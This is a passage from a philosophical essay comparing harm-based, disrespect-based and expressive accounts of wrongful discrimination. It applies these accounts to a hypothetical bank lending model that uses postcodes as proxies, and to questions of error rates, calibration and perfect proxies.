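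Thomsen argues that this diagnosis can account for many of the distinctions that matter to defenders of the disrespect account. Suppose that fish have moral status but all the evidence available to someone suggests otherwise. If she discounts their interests, she is merely unfortunate. Someone who is too hasty to consider another's interests is reckless, and someone whose hostility leads him to convince himself that a group is inferior is worse. A person who knows that others are his equals and discounts their interests anyway is probably the most blameworthy. Judgements about blame follow much the same pattern as the judgements that Eidelson explains by degrees of disrespect. Defenders of his account therefore cannot rely on the intuition that a disrespectful act is wrong until they show that it is not an intuition about the agent.

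Thomsen applies this test to the version of the Helen case in which she rejects nobody, but keeps dark-skinned applicants away from Cambridge by getting them an additional offer from Oxford, which they prefer. In his variant, Helen has no prejudice, gives every applicant's interests equal weight, and manipulates admissions by race only to win a drunken bet. Her conduct still seems to him about as bad, though it is no longer disrespectful. Perhaps we were reacting to her breach of professional duty, to the risk of segregation and offence, or to her character. A defender of the disrespect account can object that using applicants' race to win a bet is itself a way of failing to take them seriously as persons, even if the bettor makes sure that none of them loses out, because Eidelson's idea of respect for persons requires more than giving their interests equal weight.

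Philosophers who accept the distinction between acts and agents disagree about what it implies for discrimination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alexander gave up the disrespect account because he came to think that the distinction undermines it altogether. Scanlon treats discrimination as an exception. Employers have wide discretion over whom to dismiss, so an otherwise permissible dismissal can become impermissible because the employer's reason was the employee's sex. Thomsen adds that someone can reject the disrespect account and still hold that mental states sometimes affect permissibility. An employer who believes that women are men's moral equals might deliberately choose a hiring procedure that excludes women because it raises profits. Someone who thinks that bad intentions can make acts worse can criticise this employer without mentioning disrespect.

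In *But Thinking Makes It So* (2025), Garrett Cullity and Daniel Wodak try to explain why discrimination should be an exception. They argue that a bad attitude turns a permissible act into a wrong one when people express it by discriminating against members of marginalised groups, though they do not claim that it does so generally. Their reason is that such acts partly constitute, rather than cause, these groups' lower social and moral standing. An employer who discounts a woman's interests because of her sex need not cause a later drop in her standing, since being treated this way by others is part of what it is to have a lower standing.

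This proposal gives the disrespect account the principled limit it needed to answer Thomsen's first premise. Whether an attitude matters can depend on whether the victim's group is marginalised. The proposal may even explain the case of Red and White. If Yorks are marginalised, Red's experiments help to constitute their low standing, while White's contempt for Lancasters has no such effect.

However, the proposal does not explain what is wrong with contemptuous discrimination against a member of a dominant group, which is wrong on Eidelson's account in the same way as any other contemptuous discrimination. It also depends on subordinate standing being bad. If such standing is bad because it makes people's lives worse, Lippert-Rasmussen can treat it as a harm, though he would have to count harms that single acts help to constitute as well as those they cause. If it is bad because it denies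 people respect, the proposal presupposes that disrespect matters morally in itself.

### What respect presupposes

In *Born Free and Equal?*, Lippert-Rasmussen raises a more general doubt about explaining wrongs by disrespect. Suppose disrespecting someone means acting against the moral reasons her status gives us. We would then have to know what those reasons require before we could tell whether an act is disrespectful. Respect would be "parasitic on a prior account of what these moral requirements are", and calling an act disrespectful would only repeat that it violates them.

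Thomsen's formula avoids the simplest form of this objection because it defines disrespect by how the agent weighs reasons. A person can weigh someone's interests correctly and still act against them, without disrespect, when other reasons are stronger. But the formula refers to the weight that interests deserve, and Eidelson's principle allows people to discount interests for a good reason, so both need a prior view about which reasons are good. This does not necessarily defeat the account. Negligence also presupposes a standard of care, yet calling a careless driver negligent still explains what he did wrong. The dependence does limit what the account can settle. If two people disagree about whether a past injustice justifies favouring one group of applicants, telling them to respect everyone's interests will not resolve the dispute.

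A further objection concerns the assumption that people have equal moral status. *Wrongful Discrimination Without Equal, Basic Moral Status* points to doubts that Peter Singer and others have raised about it. Humans differ in the capacities, such as rationality, that might give them a higher status than animals, and it is hard to find a capacity that all humans share equally. Lippert-Rasmussen argues that we cannot rule out that people have unequal moral status, though he does not conclude that they do. If they do, he argues, failing to treat people as moral equals cannot be what makes discrimination wrong.

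He proposes two alternatives, which he calls "anti-inegalitarian". One rejects almost all inequalities of status and the other rejects all of them, but neither asserts that people have equal status. Rejecting inequality differs from asserting equality because, if people's statuses were not comparable at all, nobody would rank above anybody else and nobody would be equal either. Someone who treated black people as inferior would still be assuming a ranking that does not exist. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks these alternatives keep many of the attractions of an account based on moral equality and are in some ways preferable to it.

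The objection is strongest against Eidelson's formulation, which starts from people's equal value. Thomsen's ratio does not require equality, since an agent can discount someone's interests relative to their true weight, whatever that weight is. But a defender who adopted the ratio for this reason would have to accept the unwelcome implication that, if people with severe cognitive disabilities had lower moral status, giving their interests less weight than other people's would not be disrespectful. The harm-based account faces a version of the same difficulty, because harms to people whose interests counted for less would also count for less, though it would still imply that such harms matter.

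### What lay people think

Supporters of the harm-based and disrespect accounts have both claimed that ordinary moral opinion is partly on their side. In *Does harm or disrespect make discrimination wrong?* (2025), Bjørn Hallsson, Andreas Albertsen, Viki Pedersen and Lippert-Rasmussen tested these claims with an experiment in which participants judged short descriptions of cases. The participants' judgements indicated that both harm and disrespect make discrimination wrong. The researchers took this as some support for pluralism over accounts that appeal only to harm or only to disrespect.

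The result matters because much of the evidence for moral theories of discrimination comes from intuitions about cases, and philosophers who have spent years defending a theory may not have typical intuitions. The result also makes it harder for either side to claim that ordinary opinion supports only its view. It does not show that lay people are right, or refute Thomsen's second premise, which is only that disrespect makes no difference in some cases. The finding is also hard to interpret because people who call a disrespectful act more wrong may be expressing disapproval of the person who did it. To rule this out, researchers would have to ask about the act and the person separately, and participants would have to keep the two questions apart.

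In *Moral Judgments of Discrimination*, a later preregistered experiment, Hallsson and Hvid asked 1,019 participants to judge cases of sex discrimination at work that varied in the disrespect the act expressed and the disrespect shown in the employer's deliberation. Participants of all political affiliations responded to what the act expressed, which Hellman's theory emphasises, but only Republicans and Independents responded to the degree of disrespect in the employer's deliberation, which Eidelson considers fundamental. This is a problem for defenders of Eidelson's account who appeal to common opinion. However, Democrats may have condemned the discrimination so strongly in every version that they had little room for a harsher verdict, in which case their answers would not show that they think an employer's deliberation is morally irrelevant.

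## What the accounts imply for algorithms

Eidelson's account, like the experiments that tested it, assumes that somebody deliberates about the person who loses out. Banks, employers and courts now leave many decisions to software or follow its recommendations, and software does not deliberate about anyone. A theory that explains why it was wrong to fire a woman for her sex may therefore not adequately explain what is wrong when a bank uses a formula to refuse her a loan.

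### How a model disadvantages a group it does not record

A bank can train a model on its past loans to predict which applicants will repay. The bank supplies facts about each past borrower, such as income and postcode, and whether the borrower repaid. A training program then adjusts the weight of each fact until the model's predictions fit the outcomes as closely as possible. The model scores each new applicant, and the bank refuses those who score below a threshold.

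Hellman (2025) explains in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* that leaving race and sex out of the data does not make the model neutral. If race is correlated with repayment, the trained model will use other traits, called proxies, that carry much of the same information, even if nobody has a motive to discriminate. If the law prohibited the use of postcodes, the model would use another trait that predicts slightly less well, and then another if that one were prohibited too.

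In a hypothetical case, a bank's lending model relies heavily on postcodes. The applicants include 1,600 creditworthy people, who would repay, and half of them belong to an ethnic minority. The model wrongly rejects a quarter of the creditworthy applicants who live in poor districts and, for simplicity, none who live elsewhere. Landlords and lenders once kept the minority out of richer districts, so 400 of its 800 creditworthy applicants live in poor ones, compared with 120 of the majority's 800. The model therefore wrongly rejects 100 minority applicants and 30 majority applicants, even though it gives the same score to any two people with the same recorded details. The bank could have avoided most of these mistakes, without making other applicants worse off, by adding records of rent payments.

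### Who can do wrong when a model decides

We can ask whether the model wrongs the rejected applicants, and whether the people who build or use it do. In *Three lessons for and from algorithmic discrimination*, Thomsen reads "agent" in Lippert-Rasmussen's definition of discrimination liberally enough to include software. On this reading, a model can discriminate directly if it uses group membership as a variable, and indirectly if it uses only proxies for it. An employer who builds a hiring model to keep women out also discriminates directly when he chooses the model, but his intention does not affect whether the model itself discriminates directly or indirectly.

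A model that discriminates in this descriptive sense need not wrong anyone. Thomsen assumes, as most people do, that current decision systems have no mental states, so they cannot hold anyone in contempt or neglect anyone's interests. Even the disadvantage often comes from how people use the predictions. In one of his examples, a hospital's model accurately predicts who has a dangerous disease, partly from patients' sex and ethnicity, and doctors treat the people it identifies. In a racist and sexist dystopia, the authorities use identical predictions to kill women and members of minorities who have the disease. The loan model, too, only estimates the chance of repayment. The bank chooses to refuse the loan when the score is low, though it could look more closely at the application instead. If anyone wrongs the applicants, it is the developer, the bank or both.

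### One model and three developers

Any of three developers might have built the bank's model, with the same results and the same better alternative available:

- The hostile developer chooses postcodes in order to exclude the minority. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) calls this "masking" and suggests that accidental discrimination by proxy is probably more common.
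- The careless developer never considers how the model will affect the minority.
- The careful developer gives the minority's interests their full weight. She compares the two groups' error rates and searches for a better model, but understandably misses the one that uses rent records.

These verdicts apply the theories to this example and are not Lippert-Rasmussen's own. On the disrespect account, the hostile developer wrongs the minority applicants, and so does the careless one, because respecting people includes trying to find out what their interests are. The careful developer does not wrong them. On the harm-based account, the verdict is the same for all three developers, because the same people lose the same loans, most of which they would have received under the better model. On Hellman's account, the verdict depends on what refusing loans in this way publicly means, so it is also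 the same for all three if that meaning is the same whoever built the model.

The harm-based account does not distinguish the hostile developer's act from the careful developer's, which may seem a weakness. Lippert-Rasmussen replies that a bad motive reflects on the agent, not the act. This reply is more convincing here than in the case of the fired woman, because the motive is further removed from the decision. The developer may have left years ago, and the bank's staff may know nothing about her reasons. An applicant whom the bank refuses receives the same treatment whoever wrote the software. Still, an applicant who learned that somebody had designed the model to keep people like her out would probably think she had a further complaint, at least against the designer.

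### Negligence and public meaning

A defender of the disrespect account can look for the disrespect in how people design or use a model. Moreau takes this approach to indirect discrimination in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that people who unjustifiably disadvantage a group without meaning to are negligent, and that their negligence is disrespectful because they do not treat the group's interests as equally important to their own or other people's. This explains what the careless developer did wrong, and it also applies to a bank that buys a model and never checks whom it rejects.

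How much checking developers and banks owe to applicants presumably depends on how much damage an unchecked model might do, so a defender of this approach needs a view about harm before she can identify negligence. The two accounts are still distinct. The careless developer would have been negligent even if his model had happened to treat both groups well and harmed nobody, and the careful developer's model does avoidable harm although she is not negligent. People who think that the 100 rejected applicants have the same complaint in the careful developer's case will find the harm-based account more plausible, while those who think she was merely unlucky will prefer Moreau's view.

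Hellman's account does not depend on the developer's state of mind. In *When is algorithmic discrimination wrong?* (2024), the philosopher Karoline Reinhardt argues that this makes it especially suitable for algorithms. Hellman requires neither felt humiliation nor a bad intention, and both are often missing when algorithms discriminate. People may not know that a model has treated them differently, and in "emergent discrimination" seemingly harmless proxies combine during training to produce a pattern that no developer intended. Reinhardt rejects Hellman's requirement of power, though a bank would meet it because it has power over its applicants.

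Reinhardt shows that Hellman's account does not require intention. It is harder to show that the models in question express anything demeaning. Refusing loans by postcode may well express something demeaning in a country with a history of redlining, in which lenders refused to serve minority districts. But a model may instead rely on an obscure combination of shopping habits and phone settings. That combination has no history that would give it a public meaning, and the people it disadvantages may never identify it. Emergent discrimination will often work this way, so Hellman's account may fit it less well than it fits discrimination by postcode.

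Sangiovanni's view suggests a way to fill this gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he takes indirect discrimination to express disregard or indifference towards disadvantaged groups. A bank might express indifference by using an untested model, whatever traits the model relies on. This covers the careless developer, but the careful developer's work does not seem to express indifference, so the proposal leads to much the same verdicts as Moreau's.

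Reinhardt argues that demeaning people is wrong because, as Immanuel Kant held, we owe everyone respect. She leaves open who owes that respect when a model distinguishes between people, asking whether the duty can transfer to technology or whether people who witness a violation have their own duty to respond. The case of the loan model may not require either duty, because the bank adopted the model and can stop using it.

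### Past injustice and unjust patterns

Hellman explains indirect discrimination by a duty not to compound injustice, a separate principle that does not rely on demeaning messages. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who disadvantage victims of an injustice on the basis of a trait that reflects it become implicated in the earlier wrong and amplify its effects. The loan model is a clear case, because housing discrimination concentrated the minority in poor districts and the bank now counts living there against them. The principle applies equally to all three developers, and it covers obscure proxies as well as postcodes if past injustice explains the correlation.

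The principle also applies to accurate predictions. Some minority applicants would fail to repay because earlier discrimination left their families without savings. A perfectly accurate model would reject them, and so would seem to compound the injustice. Some people will welcome this implication, since accuracy does not make the applicants' position any fairer. Others will doubt that a lender wrongs a person by refusing her a loan she cannot repay, when other people caused her poverty. A defender can say that the duty not to compound injustice is only pro tanto and that the bank's reasons outweigh it in such cases.

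Eidelson is among those who question whether compounding injustice wrongs the individuals concerned. He makes the argument in *Patterned Equality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (2021) and also presented it at the Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness (2020). He is more worried that predictive models can sustain or worsen patterns that undermine equality of status and opportunity. He thinks this danger may be the central concern, apart from any personal wrong to the people whose behaviour a model predicts. The concern does not depend on whether past discrimination produced the pattern. If the minority were poor for some other reason, a model that kept it poor would be just as worrying.

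This position is consistent with *Discrimination and Disrespect*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eidelson argued there that indirect discrimination is not really discrimination in the moral sense. He warned that if every act that leaves a disadvantaged group worse off counted as discrimination, a state's failure to increase funding for middle schools would count too. He thought the law may still have good reasons to prohibit indirect discrimination, because doing so opens up opportunities for disadvantaged groups. His disrespect account therefore need not explain what is wrong with the careful developer's model.

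Eidelson and Lippert-Rasmussen are therefore much closer on algorithms than on the secret firing. Both can object to the loan model because of what it does to people who are already badly off. They may still disagree about who can complain. On the harm-based account, the 100 rejected applicants can complain because they are worse off than they would otherwise have been. If the only objection is that the model entrenches a pattern, using it may be impermissible without wronging any of them.

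### Harm that moves from one group to another

A harm-based account has to say which harms a model causes, and unequal error rates are an unreliable guide to them. In *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, Thomsen argues there is no moral reason to equalise such rates for its own sake. The bank could equalise them by wrongly rejecting 70 more majority applicants, which would hurt those 70 and help nobody. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen examines calibration, another statistical test, which a model passes if a given score indicates the same probability in every group. Some defenders of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, argue that fairness requires only calibration, even though the tool wrongly labels black offenders as future reoffenders more often than white ones. Lippert-Rasmussen replies that in ordinary settings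 such as hiring, we do not think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias, and he finds it hard to see why algorithms should be different.

Thomsen asks instead whether anyone could have avoided the bad results. If retraining would help the minority without making the majority worse off, as adding the rent records would, the model clearly causes harm. If no available model or human procedure could do better for the minority, the higher error rate does not harm that group in this way.

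The difficult cases lie in between, where a developer can help one group only at the expense of another. Suppose the bank has a fixed sum to lend, there are no better data, and any model would wrongly refuse 130 creditworthy people. The existing model wrongly refuses 100 people in one group and 30 in the other, but a different model could wrongly refuse 65 in each. Since the total would be the same, the harm-based account seems unable to object to the existing division. Thomsen calls this the "musical chairs" objection.

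Lippert-Rasmussen answers that the same refusal harms some people more than others, because members of disadvantaged groups are often poorer and have fewer alternatives. Suppose that a wrongful refusal costs a minority applicant three units of well-being and a majority applicant two. Wrongly refusing 100 minority and 30 majority applicants, as in the existing division, then does 360 units of harm (100 × 3 + 30 × 2), while wrongly refusing 65 of each does 325 (65 × 3 + 65 × 2). Unequal treatment can also spread stigma and distrust through a whole group. Lippert-Rasmussen also gives extra weight to the worse off, which is a further reason to protect the minority.

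These figures also show that the answer depends little on equality. If all 130 mistakes fell on the majority, the harm would be only 260 units, so unless other harms intervened, that division would be better than an equal one on this account. Thomsen accepts that reducing harm will often require developers to treat groups differently by design, and the bank would then have to record the group membership it had left out. If both groups were equally vulnerable and equally well off, and no stigma followed, the two divisions would be equally good on this account. Thomsen does not claim that harm is the only thing that can make algorithmic discrimination bad.

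### Perfect proxies

Postcodes are an imperfect proxy, because some majority applicants live in the poor districts and many minority applicants do not. Suppose training produces a combination of traits that every member of the minority has and nobody else does. The model still does not record ethnicity, but it could reject exactly the people an openly racist rule would reject.

Lippert-Rasmussen and Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre argue that such cases do not fit the usual categories of direct and indirect discrimination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains their reasoning with a height rule in an imaginary world where all women are under five feet ten and all men are taller. An employer who fires everyone under that height does not seem to discriminate directly, because his decisions do not rely on representing anyone as a woman. He does not seem to discriminate indirectly either, because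 height matches sex so reliably that the rule works just as a rule about sex would. Yet he clearly discriminates, so in *Neither Direct, Nor Indirect* (2025), Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen propose a third category, "non-direct" discrimination, which they think covers important types of algorithmic discrimination and some cases of implicit bias.

Under Thomsen's simpler classification, a model discriminates directly only when it uses group membership as a variable, so a perfect proxy is an extreme case of indirect discrimination. But this puts the perfect proxy in the same class as a rule that slightly disadvantages a group, and in a different class from an openly racist rule that gives identical results. The classification can have legal consequences, because American law requires a much stronger justification for treating people differently by race than for a neutral rule with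 unequal effects.

Hellman doubts that anyone can settle what counts as a proxy without first deciding why the law protects traits such as race. On one statistical view, a trait is a proxy for race only if it would stop being predictive once we controlled for race. Postcodes usually would not count, because they also reflect wealth and income. On a second view, a trait is a proxy if past injustice explains its correlation with race. On a third, it is a proxy if someone chose it in order to select by race, so postcodes are a proxy when the hostile developer uses them but not when the careful developer uses the same ones.

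A third category does not by itself explain why using a perfect proxy is wrong. In *Learning to Discriminate*, Davies and Douglas (2020) discuss the problem in criminal sentencing and argue that, on some theories, using a perfect proxy for race is as wrong as explicit racial profiling. The harm-based account tends to support this conclusion because the same people suffer the same losses, although an openly racist rule may cause extra humiliation. On the disrespect account, whether using the proxy is wrong still depends on what the people who adopted the model knew and considered.

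### The case against a single explanation

In *Wrongful Discrimination*, Lippert-Rasmussen compares accounts based on harm, disrespect and social relations of inequality. He concludes that each can explain some standard cases of direct discrimination, but that all of them explain indirect discrimination, implicit bias and algorithmic discrimination less well. He calls the prospects of monism, the view that a single feature makes discrimination wrong, "bleak". This is a notable change, since he had defended a harm-based explanation for years.

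Social-equality accounts hold that discrimination is wrong because it makes or keeps some people the social inferiors of others. The political philosopher Niko Kolodny argues that people have a claim against inferiority, and that we need this claim to explain why they are entitled to non-discriminatory treatment. In *Kolodny on discrimination* (2025), Lippert-Rasmussen agrees that this claim explains important aspects of that entitlement, but argues that other aspects remain unexplained even when we add the other claims Kolodny recognises.

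Indirect discrimination is especially puzzling for these accounts because a rule can disadvantage a group even when nobody applying it regards the group's members as inferior. In *When Do Unequal Results Amount to Wrongful Indirect Discrimination?* (2025), Cossette-Lefebvre responds by appealing to structural disadvantage as well as negligence. In the loan example, he could point out that people without credit find it harder to buy homes and start businesses, which helps keep the minority in a lower position. This is a good objection to a model that most lenders use, but a weaker one against a single small bank whose refusals don't affect anybody's standing.

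Implicit bias is a problem mainly for the disrespect account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on Lippert-Rasmussen's book, describes such a bias as a reflex response to someone's group that never enters conscious reflection, even in people who sincerely reject the bias. If it plays no part in deliberation, it is hard to call it a failure to deliberate properly. Eidelson replies that people can still treat someone's group as a reason without noticing. This reply doesn't apply to the loan model, which has no reasons at all, so he has to look for disrespect in the people responsible for it.

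The loan example, which again is not Lippert-Rasmussen's, supports his conclusion in one respect, because the accounts fail in different cases and a pluralist can appeal to one where another fails. On the disrespect account, the careful developer's work is not wrong, although the model does avoidable harm. Hellman's account of demeaning acts barely applies to obscure proxies. On the harm-based account, when the number of mistakes is fixed and everyone is equally vulnerable, it doesn't matter who bears the mistakes, even if a hostile developer arranged for the minority to bear most of them.

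A monist can reject this by following Eidelson in treating direct discrimination as the only real kind and explaining the other cases by general principles of justice. That would keep a single explanation of discrimination, but it would no longer cover many of the cases that now worry people most. Pluralism has a limit too. Suppose a careful developer uses an obscure proxy unconnected with past injustice, the number of mistakes is fixed, all the applicants are equally vulnerable, and nobody's social standing changes. Then nothing wrong has happened on any of these accounts, even if one group bears most of the mistakes. The pluralist must either accept that conclusion or find another wrong-making feature to add to the list.
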